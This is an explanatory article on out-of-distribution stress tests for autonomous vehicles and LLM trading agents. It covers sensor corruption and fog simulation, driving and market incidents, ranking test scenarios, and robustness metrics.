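# Out-of-distribution stress tests for autonomous vehicles and AI trading agents

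## What these tests are and what they test

An out-of-distribution stress test gives an AI system inputs unlike those used to develop it and records whether it still acts safely. Engineers test self-driving cars by degrading or faking sensor data, for instance by adding fog to camera images. In finance, researchers test trading agents, which are programs that use a learned model to decide what to buy or sell and can place the orders themselves. These tests may use a market crash or a false news story. Both kinds of software learned their behavior from examples, so nobody can tell from the code how they will act in situations the examples did not cover.

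### Why a good average is not enough

Developers usually test a learned system on data that resemble its training data and report an average, which weights each condition by how often it occurs. If dense fog covers one test drive in a thousand, a car that crashes on every foggy drive and no other still finishes 99.9% of its drives safely. Driving more miles is a slow remedy because each extra hour yields mostly common scenes. *Dash2Sim* (2026), a paper on building simulations from dashcam video, gives this as the reason rare events are so expensive to collect.

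Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, tested camera-based driving models in a simulator, changing one feature of the surroundings at a time. Going from day to night cut performance by about 31%, and so did going from country roads to city streets. Moderate rain cut it by about 7%. An average of these figures would hide how much more darkness affects the models than rain does.

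Tests of trading agents often cover too short a period to include a crisis. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of agents built on large language models (LLMs), the text-trained models behind chatbots. Ten studies used real market prices and gave dates precise enough to check, and in eight of them the longest continuous test lasted less than a year.

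*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines LLM trading agents over longer periods. One agent, FinMem, had a published gain of 61.8% on Tesla shares over six months in 2022 and 2023, when simply holding the shares lost 20.5%. On 91 randomly drawn stocks, in test windows spread over two decades, FinMem lost about 0.1% a year, while holding the same stocks earned 6.7%. Rare conditions explain only part of this drop, because Li and colleagues changed the stocks as well as the period, and their rerun of the original Tesla test gave only 5.3% or 19.9%, depending on the language model. Their breakdown by market phase shows the effect of market conditions more directly. The LLM agents were too cautious in rising markets and lost heavily in falling ones.

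### Distribution shift and out-of-distribution inputs

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it receives in use. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that was rare or absent in the original data. The shift can be gradual. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, lists dirt building up on a sensor and an update to the sensor's software as causes.

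*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes several kinds of distribution shift. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, changes while the relation between an input and its correct answer, *p(y|x)*, stays the same. This happens when a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night, because the pixels differ but the correct label for a pedestrian doesn't. In a concept shift, *p(x)* stays the same and *p(y|x)* changes. An example in trading would be if a headline about rising interest rates were a reason to sell bank stocks in one decade and a reason to buy them in another.

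An engineer who adds fog to a picture of a pedestrian already knows the right answer, but there is no known right trade in an invented market crash. Researchers have to judge the trading agent by something else, such as how much it loses.

Being rare in the training data is also different from being outside what a system is designed to handle. A driving system has an operational design domain, the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers intend it to handle. Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs as an example. For a car developed for the European market, a Chinese sign is outside the domain. A European sign that appeared in only a handful of training images is inside it, even though the model may never have learned that sign. The makers are responsible for a correct response to the rare European sign. Outside the domain, the most one can ask for is a good fallback, a safe action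 the system takes when it can no longer rely on its inputs, such as stopping the car or halting trading.

A stress test is a trial under deliberately extreme or faulty conditions, with a stated criterion for failure. Not every stress test is out-of-distribution. For example, rush-hour traffic is hard for an autonomous vehicle, but it is not new to a vehicle whose training data include a lot of it.

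### Where bad input comes from

Some bad input comes from natural change. For example, fog can hide the road from a camera, and a market crash can move prices further in a day than they moved in months of the agent's training data. In both cases, the data accurately record unusual conditions, and nothing has malfunctioned.

With faults, by contrast, the data no longer match the world. A camera may stop working, or a price feed may go stale, so that the agent keeps receiving the last price after the market has moved. Stale data are hard to detect because each number looks ordinary. *Agentic Trading*, a survey of the field by Xia, You and colleagues (2026), describes a milder form that needs no breakdown, in which an agent pairs the newest available news item with the current price even though the news is hours old.

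Then there is deliberate deception. Sensor spoofing means sending false signals to a sensor so that it reports things that are absent or misses things that are present. An attacker can also leave the sensor alone and alter the scene, as in a well-known experiment, which the National Academies recount, where an altered stop sign led an image classifier to label it a speed limit sign. The trading counterpart is fake news. A false press release about the company Emulex in 2000 wiped out $2.2 billion of its value in 16 minutes, according to Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*

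Driving researchers generally reserve the word "corruption" for a defined change to input data that imitates weather, noise or a sensor fault, without an attacker. They treat attacks separately because engineers can estimate how often a city has fog or a camera fails, but attacks have no such frequency, since an attacker can look for the weakest point and wait for the worst moment. The National Academies use "AI corruption" more broadly, to include attacks. Fog, a failing part and an attack can still leave similar gaps in a car's sensor data.

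### The driving system

A self-driving car usually carries several kinds of sensor. Cameras record color and detail but do not measure distance directly. LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses and returns a set of 3D points known as a point cloud. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and how fast an object is approaching. Satellite positioning locates the car on the map. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) used a Volkswagen Passat with five cameras, three LiDAR units and a satellite receiver whose corrected position is accurate to about 2 centimeters.

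Software then works in stages. Perception turns the sensor data into a description of the surroundings, often by combining data from several sensors (sensor fusion). Planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and braking.

In a modular design, these stages are separate programs. Lambertenghi and colleagues ran a modular system that removes the ground from the LiDAR point cloud, groups the remaining points into clusters, draws a box around each cluster and passes the boxes to a planner. In an end-to-end design, developers train the whole system, from sensor input to driving action, toward one goal. The same team also ran a simple end-to-end system, a neural network that turns a camera image into a steering command. The term now covers much more than such simple networks. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*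 that many current end-to-end systems still build maps and track objects internally, but learn to do so in ways that serve the final driving plan.

Testers can observe more of the modular stack's processing than the steering network's. In the modular stack, they can remove points from the point cloud and count how many parked cars the perception module still detects. The steering network outputs only steering commands, so testers have to work backwards from a bad command to find its cause.

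### The trading agent

A trading agent takes in prices, trading volumes and often text such as news and company reports. Its model turns these into a decision, which becomes an order, and the executed order changes the agent's portfolio of cash and holdings. One of the simplest LLM traders, in *FinEvo* (2026), receives a set of market indicators and recent news, chooses to buy, sell or hold, and trades a fixed quantity each time. In *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026), one LLM agent reads company news, another follows the wider economy, and a coordinator decides how much to put in each stock and how much to keep in cash. Fixed rules then place the orders.

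Reinforcement-learning agents, an older type, learn by trial and error. The agent observes the state of the market, acts, receives a reward (usually some measure of profit), and adjusts its policy, the rule that maps states to actions, to increase its total reward. A language-model agent instead starts from a model already trained on an enormous amount of text, and reasons in words about whatever its prompt contains.

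A false headline can mislead a language-model agent directly, but it affects an agent that uses only prices once other traders act on it. It is also easier to tell what is out-of-distribution for a reinforcement-learning agent, because its developer can list the price history it trained on. A language model's training data may include accounts of the crash that the tester replays, including how it ended. Xu and colleagues found that 11 of the 16 applicable studies reported nothing about this possibility.

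### The parts of a test

Every such test has the same five parts. The table sets the camera experiment of Lambertenghi and colleagues beside an invented trading test.

| Part | Driving test | Invented trading test |
|---|---|---|
| System | Camera network steering a real car | Agent managing a portfolio of ten stocks |
| Changed input | Live images with added rain, glare, blur and other effects | Past prices with enlarged daily swings |
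| Severity | Five levels, strongest first | Two, three and four times normal volatility |
| Measured outcome | Share of route completed, distance from the normal path, steadiness of steering | Largest drawdown |
| Failure criterion | Collision, leaving the road, steering too much or too little in a turn, or steering too erratic to start | Drawdown above 20% |

Volatility is the standard deviation of returns over a stated period, usually expressed per year. Drawdown is the fall in a price or portfolio value from a stated high or reference value.

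Raising the severity level does not always increase the error. Lambertenghi and colleagues stepped down to a weaker level only after a failure, which saves time on the road but assumes that a car that copes with level 5 will cope with level 3. In their tests on recorded images, the error rose steadily with severity for only about three quarters of the same effects.

Whether an agent beats the market can also depend on whether the test measures returns or drawdown. From March to August 2026, Jia and colleagues' agent gained 34.5% in a simulated-money account, against 14.4% for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, but its largest drawdown was also bigger. Even a small loss in a crash may not be a sign of skill. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), all six models lost less than SPY in the falling market of 2022, entirely because they held less stock. A fixed rule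 to keep part of the money in cash helped in the same way in 2022 but hurt in the 2020 rebound.

### Open loop and closed loop

An open-loop test runs a system on recorded data, so its outputs do not affect its later inputs. Lambertenghi and colleagues recorded a 128-second drive of 3,840 images, altered the images, and compared a driving network's steering commands for the altered images with its commands for the originals.

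In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change its later inputs. The team also altered the live camera images while the network steered the Passat along a city street at 20 km/h. A wrong command moved the car, which changed the camera's view, and the network had to steer from the new position. Most closed-loop testing takes place in simulators for safety.

Open-loop tests are cheap and exactly repeatable, but they cannot show whether errors compound or whether the system recovers. Guan and colleagues describe how errors compound in a car trained to imitate good drivers. The car drifts slightly into a position good drivers seldom reach, so its training data contain few examples of what to do there, and it makes a larger error. A closed loop can therefore produce out-of-distribution inputs even in clear weather.

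How well an open-loop test predicts closed-loop driving depends on what it measures. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for the same driving models on both kinds of test. Among seven models, the one whose planned path lay closest to the human driver's had the second-worst closed-loop driving score, and the rank correlation between path error and driving score was a weak −0.36. An open-loop score that checks for collisions, staying on the road and making progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score across eight models. However, eight models is a small sample, and these tests did not use corrupted inputs, so the same score might not identify the model that fails in fog.

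The usual open-loop test for trading agents is the backtest, a run on past market data in which prices stay as recorded, whatever the agent buys or sells. Xia and colleagues count backtests as closed-loop, and the agent's trades do change its own cash and holdings. To close the loop with the market, a tester needs a real market or a simulated one in which orders move prices.

### Fog does not react, but markets do

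A trading agent can worsen the market crash it is responding to, whereas a self-driving car can affect other drivers but not the fog. When the agent sells into a falling market, it pushes the price down a little further, and some of the other agents tracking that stock may sell in response. This effect is negligible for one small order in a heavily traded share, so a backtest loses little by ignoring it, but it matters when the order is large or when many agents run on the same model and use the same news. Xu and colleagues conclude that a backtest of a single agent cannot establish the risk to the market as a whole.

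Severity also means different things in driving and trading tests. An engineer can hold fog at level 3 for the whole run, but a researcher who starts a 10% price fall in a simulated market cannot hold it at 10%, because the agents under test will deepen or cushion it with their own orders.

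## Choosing the scenarios

Six kinds of weather, four of lighting, five of road, ten events ahead of the car and five sensor faults make 6,000 combinations. Five severity levels raise that to 30,000, more than any team has time to run on a road. Testers shorten the list using the system's stated operating limits, an analysis of how it could cause harm, and past incidents. They then rank the remaining scenarios by likelihood and harm.

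### Operating limits

Engineers write an operational design domain as a list of conditions, and testers can derive tests from each one. Suppose a robotaxi company lets its cars drive in fog as long as visibility stays above 100 meters. Testers would try fog with visibility well above that limit, where the car should drive normally, and fog with visibility close to it. They would also drop visibility to 50 meters mid-trip to check whether the car detects that it has left its domain and falls back safely.

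This only works if the limits are measurable. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), shows what a tester needs to know. The letter concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while the driver supervises. NHTSA asked in which kinds of poor visibility FSD keeps driving, in which it hands control back, and which it cannot recognize. NHTSA also asked how many seconds FSD takes to recognize the problem and alert the driver, and how far away it can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

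A tester can turn detection distances into scenarios by comparing them with stopping distances. A car traveling at speed *v* that takes *t* seconds to react and then brakes at a rate *a* needs a distance of *vt + v²/2a* to stop. With a one-second reaction and firm braking at 7 m/s², that is about 41 meters at 40 mph and 89 meters at 65 mph. If fog cuts the detection distance to 60 meters, the car can stop for a stalled truck at 40 mph on a city street but not at 65 mph on a freeway. The highest speed at which it can still stop in time is about 51 mph, so runs near that speed are the most informative.

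Stated limits are less useful when a company states very few. NHTSA asked Tesla whether several public statements were accurate, including a post by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A tester who took this literally could not exclude any conditions from the tests. NHTSA defines reduced visibility more narrowly, as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear for itself. This excludes ordinary rain, which wipers can deal with, and darkness, which headlights can.

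A trading agent's limits include which stocks it may hold, how large its orders may be and whether it may borrow. A car that leaves its limits is usually out of danger once it stops in a safe place, but an agent that stops trading still owns its shares, which can keep losing value. The test therefore has to follow the portfolio after trading stops.

### Hazard analysis

Hazard analysis starts from a harm, such as hitting a road worker, and works back to the events that could cause it. One common technique, the hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical industry. Analysts apply a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "late", to each flow in a system. For a price feed, "no" means a dead feed and "late" means stale prices, while "more" could be a misplaced decimal point that makes a share look ten times as expensive. For a LiDAR, the same words correspond to a dead unit,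 a delayed point cloud and points where there is no object.

The method also covers attacks, which Wang and Saxena divide into feeding a trading agent false market information, tampering with its prompts, tools or memory, and using a compromised agent to disturb the market for everyone else. They also rate agents separately on foreseeing a crash, reacting to it, containing the losses and recovering afterwards. Testing recovery requires a scenario that continues past the bottom of the crash, because an agent that sells promptly and never buys back looks good if the test ends there.

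Hazard analysis can identify dangers that have never occurred, but only those the analysts think of. Incident records help to identify the ones they miss.

### Driving incidents

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). By March 2026 the agency had counted nine such crashes (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026).

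FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view was poor and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

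Tesla began work on an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. All nine belong on a list of tests for the updated software, because Tesla did not claim that the update would have prevented any of them. NHTSA believes that Tesla may have under-reported crashes because limits in its data and labeling kept it from identifying them consistently. Estimates of crash likelihood based on reported crashes may therefore be too low.

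NHTSA later asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla had used to train and test the warning software. The answer would help show whether these conditions were out-of-distribution for the software or whether it failed on familiar ones. NHTSA also asked what Tesla had done to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause. A test list also needs some clear and slightly hazy scenes to check for false detections, since software that warned all the time would pass every fog test.

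In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA is examining six more incidents that may be related. The investigation was still open in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). No recall had followed by early December.

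A car can also detect a hazard and still respond badly. On April 20, 2026, an empty robotaxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reported that the incident happened during severe weather in San Antonio. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it narrowed the cars' operating limits, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was likely.

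The way cars handle closed freeway lanes has been harder to fix. In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognize ramp-closure signs and drove past them into construction zones six times. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software failed to recognize the zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software in June.

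The problem came back in the fall. Waymo recorded eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. Its new recall covered 4,488 vehicles and had no final fix at the end of November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events. A second recall came after a collision at an intersection. The car had followed a police officer's directions, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

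These incidents involve failures at different points in the driving system. In Phoenix, perception missed the closure signs. Tesla's warning software did not detect that the cameras were partly blinded. In San Antonio, the car detected the water but responded wrongly, so it would have passed a test that counted only correct detections. Testers need a different measurement for each failure: whether the system detected the object, how long it took to detect that its cameras were impaired, and what the car did after detecting the hazard.

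### Market incidents

On August 25, 2000, a 23-year-old who had bet against the shares of Emulex, a maker of computer networking equipment, issued a false press release through a news distributor he had once worked for. He claimed that the chief executive had resigned, that the company would restate its profits and that regulators were investigating it. News services repeated the story, and the shares fell from about $104 to $43 before the exchange halted trading. They recovered most of the loss that day.

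US regulators traced the steepest part of the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, to a program that a large investor was using to sell $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, contracts that follow the level of the market. The program was set to make up 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. Other automated traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Wang and Saxena note that the crash briefly erased nearly $1 trillion. Some shares traded for a cent because almost no buyers were left. The program's input was accurate, but high volume did not mean that there were plenty of willing buyers. In 2015, US authorities also charged a London trader with placing deceptive sell orders that had added to the pressure that day.

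On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell by about 1%, or $136 billion, and recovered within minutes.

Two more recent shocks give testers larger price moves. On August 5, 2024, Japan's Nikkei index fell 12.4%, its worst day since 1987, and the next day it rose 10.2%. Also on August 5, the VIX, an index of expected US volatility that Cboe calculates from quoted S&P 500 option prices, briefly passed 65, up from a close of about 23 on the previous trading day. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements later attributed much of that jump to dealers quoting unusually wide gaps between buying and selling prices for thinly traded options. An agent that used the VIX to decide how much stock to hold would have relied on a distorted number.

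In April 2025, new US tariffs sent the S&P 500 down by more than 10% in two days. On Monday, April 7, a false report that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause took the index from a loss of more than 4% to a gain of more than 3% within minutes. The White House denied the report and the gain disappeared. On Wednesday Trump announced a real 90-day pause, and the index rose 9.5%. This pair of events is more useful for testing than a single hoax, because an agent that ignored all such headlines would have been right on Monday and wrong on Wednesday. The Monday report also shows that the scenarios should include false good news as well as false bad news.

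### Ranking the list

Before a test, nobody knows how likely the system is to fail, so the tester instead rates how often the condition will arise. For a robotaxi, this depends on the size of the fleet. Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that it provides more than half a million trips a week. At that rate, a condition that occurs on one trip in a million would come up about every two weeks.

The table below uses illustrative ratings to rank some scenarios for an invented robotaxi service of that size. A likelihood of 3 means some car in the fleet will meet the condition in most weeks, 2 means several times a year, and 1 means less than once a year. A harm of 3 means a failure could kill someone, 2 that it could cause a minor collision, and 1 that it would only cause delay.

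| Robotaxi scenario | Where it comes from | Likelihood | Harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coned-off freeway lane with workers present | Waymo recalls | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Stopped car ahead in low sun | Tesla investigation | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Flooded lane on a 40 mph road | Waymo recall | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Fog thickens beyond the permitted limit mid-trip | Operating limits | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Passing truck hides an officer directing slow traffic | Waymo recall | 3 | 2 | 6 |
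| Front camera keeps repeating its last image | Hazard analysis | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Attacker hides an obstacle from the LiDAR | Hazard analysis | No estimate | 3 | None |

The usual formula for likelihood, which assumes a bell curve, can badly underestimate how often markets fall sharply. An annual volatility of 16% corresponds to a daily standard deviation of about 1% (16 divided by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year). If daily returns followed a bell curve with that standard deviation, a 6% fall in one day would happen about once in four million years. The S&P 500 fell by about that much on April 4, 2025, and by more on days in 2008, 2011 and 2020. Counting how often such days have occurred is a safer way to estimate their likelihood.

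The second table is for an agent that holds ten stocks in equal amounts, does not borrow, and fails if its drawdown exceeds 20%. Here a likelihood of 3 means several times a year, 2 means once every few years, and 1 means about once a decade or less often. A harm of 3 is a possible loss above the 20% limit, 2 is a loss of 5% to 20%, and 1 is a smaller loss.

| Trading scenario | Where it comes from | Likelihood | Harm | Product |
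|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price feed goes stale on a volatile day | Hazard analysis | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| False press release about one holding | Emulex, 2000 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Market falls 10% in two days, then rebounds | Tariff shock, 2025 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Buyers vanish and sell orders go through at absurd prices | Flash Crash, 2010 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Market falls by a third in five weeks | Pandemic crash, 2020 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
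| False headline moves the whole market by 1% | AP tweet, 2013 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The harm rating for the false press release is based on the fall in Emulex's share price, which reached 59% at the low. An agent that held a tenth of its portfolio in the stock and sold at that price would lose 5.9% of the portfolio.

Multiplying the likelihood and harm ratings is a quick way to rank scenarios, but it can push the worst outcomes down the list. Stale prices score 6, while the two scenarios that could break the agent's loss limit score 3. A sensible rule is to run every scenario with a harm rating of 3, including attacks with no likelihood estimate, and use the product to decide how much time to give the others.

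The AP tweet comes last because the table includes only one agent's losses, not the effect of many agents selling together. Robinhood, a US brokerage, had reported more than 150,000 accounts for AI trading agents by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. If many of these agents sold on the same false headline, they could cause a much larger fall than the 1% in the table.

### Preparing for the last failure

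A common objection to learning from incidents is that it prepares a system only for the last failure. Waymo's record suggests that even this can be difficult. Weeks after the flood recall, another of its cars drove into floodwater, this time in Atlanta, CBT News reported in *Waymo halts Atlanta robotaxi service after vehicle drives into flooded road*. NHTSA is also examining whether a software update from late 2025 failed to stop Waymo cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had made the fix, according to The Straits Times.

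Testers can answer part of the objection by varying the details of an incident. For the San Antonio flood, they could change the depth of the water, the speed limit, the light, the warning on the map and the behavior of the car in front. Four values for each of the five features give 1,024 versions, and software can search them for the ones most likely to cause a failure. Testers can vary the Emulex hoax in the same way by changing the company, the source and the direction of the news, and by including some true announcements.

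The variations still cover only the features that somebody thought to vary. Changing the water depth, for example, will not produce a police officer hidden by a truck. To estimate how much a list misses, testers can build it from incidents up to a certain date and check it against later ones. A list built in June 2026 from Waymo's construction-zone incidents would have covered the cones and closure signs in that fall's incidents. It would probably have missed a November incident that Rivers describes, in which a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing freeway traffic with a moving roadblock.

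## Corrupting recorded camera and LiDAR data

Software can add fog, snow, noise, sensor failures and timing errors to clear-weather recordings, so engineers can test how a perception model handles these conditions without waiting for them to occur. Because these tests are open-loop, one computer can run a long list of scenarios in days.

### The procedure

The tester needs labeled recordings, in which people have marked the true position of each car, pedestrian and other object. Many studies use nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded driving sequences with six cameras, one LiDAR and five radars. The test has four steps:

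1. Run the model on the original recordings to get its clean score.
2. Apply one corruption at one severity level to every recording.
3. Run the same model, without retraining it, on the altered recordings.
4. Compare the two scores, then repeat for every other corruption and level.

The labels stay the same at every severity level, so at the highest levels a model can lose points for missing a car that no sensor could have detected. The usual score for object-detection models is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding objects without raising false alarms.

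*Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector called MoME took about a quarter of a second to process each sample. At that speed, running it on the paper's 6,019 nuScenes samples takes about 25 minutes, and repeating the run for 21 corruptions at five levels each takes just under two days.

### What the corruptions change

Weather is only one source of bad sensor data. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts faults by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations. The paper's free toolkit has 41 routines for corrupting camera data, 27 for LiDAR and 26 for radar, each with four severity levels. It can also apply a fault in bursts, so that a sensor fails for a few frames and then recovers.

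The table gives settings from two studies on nuScenes, *RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) and *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026). Both studies concern models that turn sensor data into a bird's-eye view (BEV), an overhead map of the surroundings.

| Corruption | What the software does | Levels 1, 2 and 3 | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera noise | Adds random variation to each pixel | 10%, 20%, 30% of the image's brightness range | Zhuo and colleagues |
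| Darkness | Multiplies brightness | 0.85, 0.325, 0.3 | Zhuo and colleagues |
| Missing cameras | Blacks out some of the six views | 1, 2, 4 cameras | Zhuo and colleagues |
| Misalignment | Rotates and shifts one sensor relative to the other | 1° and 0.1 m, 2° and 0.2 m, 5° and 0.5 m | Zhang and colleagues |
| Timing error | Delays the camera or the LiDAR | 1, 2, 3 frames | Zhang and colleagues |

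Software can corrupt LiDAR data by deleting whole laser beams or narrowing the field of view. *DSRC* (2024) imitates the blur caused by fast motion by shifting each point a small random amount. Another corruption, crosstalk, adds the false points that appear when one LiDAR unit picks up another's pulses.

Misalignment and delay are hard to notice because each sensor's data look normal separately. A 5° rotation moves a point 50 meters away 4.4 meters to the side, more than the width of a lane. At ten frames a second, a three-frame delay lasts 0.3 seconds. A car approaching at 30 m/s covers 9 meters in that time, so the camera and the LiDAR would show it in different places.

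### Fog, point by point

The simplest way to add fog to a LiDAR point cloud is to delete points at random, with distant points more likely to be deleted. In one rule, a point at distance *d* remains with probability exp(−*αd*), where *α* describes how dense the fog is. With *α* = 0.02 per meter, about 82% of points remain at 10 meters, 37% at 50 meters and 14% at 100 meters. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) describes an earlier model of this type that also moves some points toward the sensor. Testers have to fix the random seed to reproduce the same fog.

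*Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021) uses a physical model of the laser pulse to add fog to recorded scans. Fog weakens the pulse on the way to an object and again on the way back, and the droplets also reflect some of the light. The simulation therefore multiplies the strength of each object's echo by exp(−2*αR*), where *α* is the fog's attenuation coefficient and *R* is the distance to the object, and calculates the strongest echo from the fog along the same line. If the fog's echo is stronger than the object's, the software replaces the point with a false one nearer the car. Otherwise, the point stays in place but becomes fainter.

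With *α* = 0.02, an object's echo keeps 67% of its strength at 10 meters, 14% at 50 meters and 2% at 100 meters. A weak echo can still register, so these percentages are not the share of points that survive. Random deletion only leaves gaps, while the physical model also creates points where there is no object. Real scans taken in fog show a half circle of such points around the sensor. *Robo3D* (2023), a set of LiDAR robustness tests, uses the physical model.

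For cameras, a standard formula mixes the color of each object with the color of the fog:

*I* = *Jt* + *A*(1 − *t*), with *t* = exp(−*βd*)

Here *J* is the original pixel, *A* is the light from the fog, *d* is the distance to whatever the pixel shows, and *β* plays the same role as *α*. With *β* = 0.02, a pixel showing a truck 50 meters away is 37% the truck's own color and 63% light from the fog. The formula needs a distance for every pixel. Mohamed and Huang estimate it from the image with a neural network, because methods that rely on LiDAR distances often leave the far background and the sky clear.

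*FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) converts these densities into visibility, the distance at which an object's contrast falls to 5% of its clear-air value. Visibility equals ln(20)/*α*, so *α* = 0.02 means visibility of about 150 meters. *FogDrive* leaves radar data unchanged because radar waves, at about 4 millimeters long, are at least 100 times the size of a fog droplet and pass through fog almost unaffected.

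Even the physical model simplifies fog by assuming it is equally dense everywhere. *Fog-FWL* (2026) used a fog machine to put patches of real fog between a LiDAR and target vehicles, and found that a patch weakens some rays much more than others. The physical model also describes fog with a few fixed coefficients, whereas *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) calculates these coefficients from the mix of droplet sizes.

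Lambertenghi and colleagues found that detailed snow models took up to about 35 seconds on average to alter a point cloud, while simpler ones kept up with a live sensor. At 35 seconds each, altering 6,019 scans at one severity level would take more than two days. The detailed models are therefore practical for recordings, which need altering only once, but too slow to use in a moving car.

*MUSES* (2024), a dataset recorded in real weather, allows a rough check of the deletion rule. An average LiDAR scan had 62,862 points in clear weather and 41,377 in fog. Combined with the published shares for each distance band, these totals imply that foggy scans had about 83% as many points as clear ones within 20 meters, 46% as many between 20 and 40 meters, and 17% as many beyond 40. The rule with *α* = 0.02 fits the nearest band but keeps too many distant points, with 55% remaining at 30 meters and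 30% at 60. Traffic and fog density vary between drives, so the comparison cannot show which formula is best, but it suggests that a rule tuned to nearby points would make simulated fog too easy at long range.

### What a severity level means

The same severity level can mean different things in different benchmarks. The densest fog in Foggy Cityscapes, a widely used set of altered street images, has a visibility of about 150 meters, which is close to the roughly 165 meters of the lightest fog in FogDrive. Steps within a scale can also be uneven. In Zhuo and colleagues' darkness test, level 2 removes far more light than level 1, but level 3 is almost the same as level 2.

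Reported results for the BEVFusion detector in snow differ widely between studies. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, its mAP averaged 28.8 over five levels of snow, against 66.9 on clean data. Thai and colleagues quote a published result of 62.8, also averaged over five levels of snow on nuScenes, against 68.5 on clean data. They warn that studies differ in how they corrupt the data, which severity levels they use and which trained copy of a model they test, and they treat results from other papers only as context.

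Physical units make levels easier to compare. Panwar and colleagues state visibility in meters. *Fog-FWL* grades its recordings by how much of an object's echo gets through: at least 70% is easy, 40% to 70% is moderate, and less than 40% is hard. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) scores the damage to each pixel from 0 to 1 and averages the scores to get a percentage for the whole image. That scale covers mud and noise as well as fog, but mud over a pedestrian counts the same as mud over the sky.

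### Robustness scores

Mean corruption error compares a model with a fixed baseline model. It comes from ImageNet-C, a 2019 test of image classifiers by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich. For each corruption *c*, the tester adds up the model's error rates *E* over all severity levels *s* and divides by the baseline's total:

CE(*c*) = Σ *E*(model, *s*, *c*) / Σ *E*(baseline, *s*, *c*)

The mean corruption error is the average of CE over all corruptions. A value below 1 means the model makes fewer errors than the baseline.

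Relative drop compares a model with itself on clean data:

Relative drop = 100 × (1 − corrupted score / clean score)

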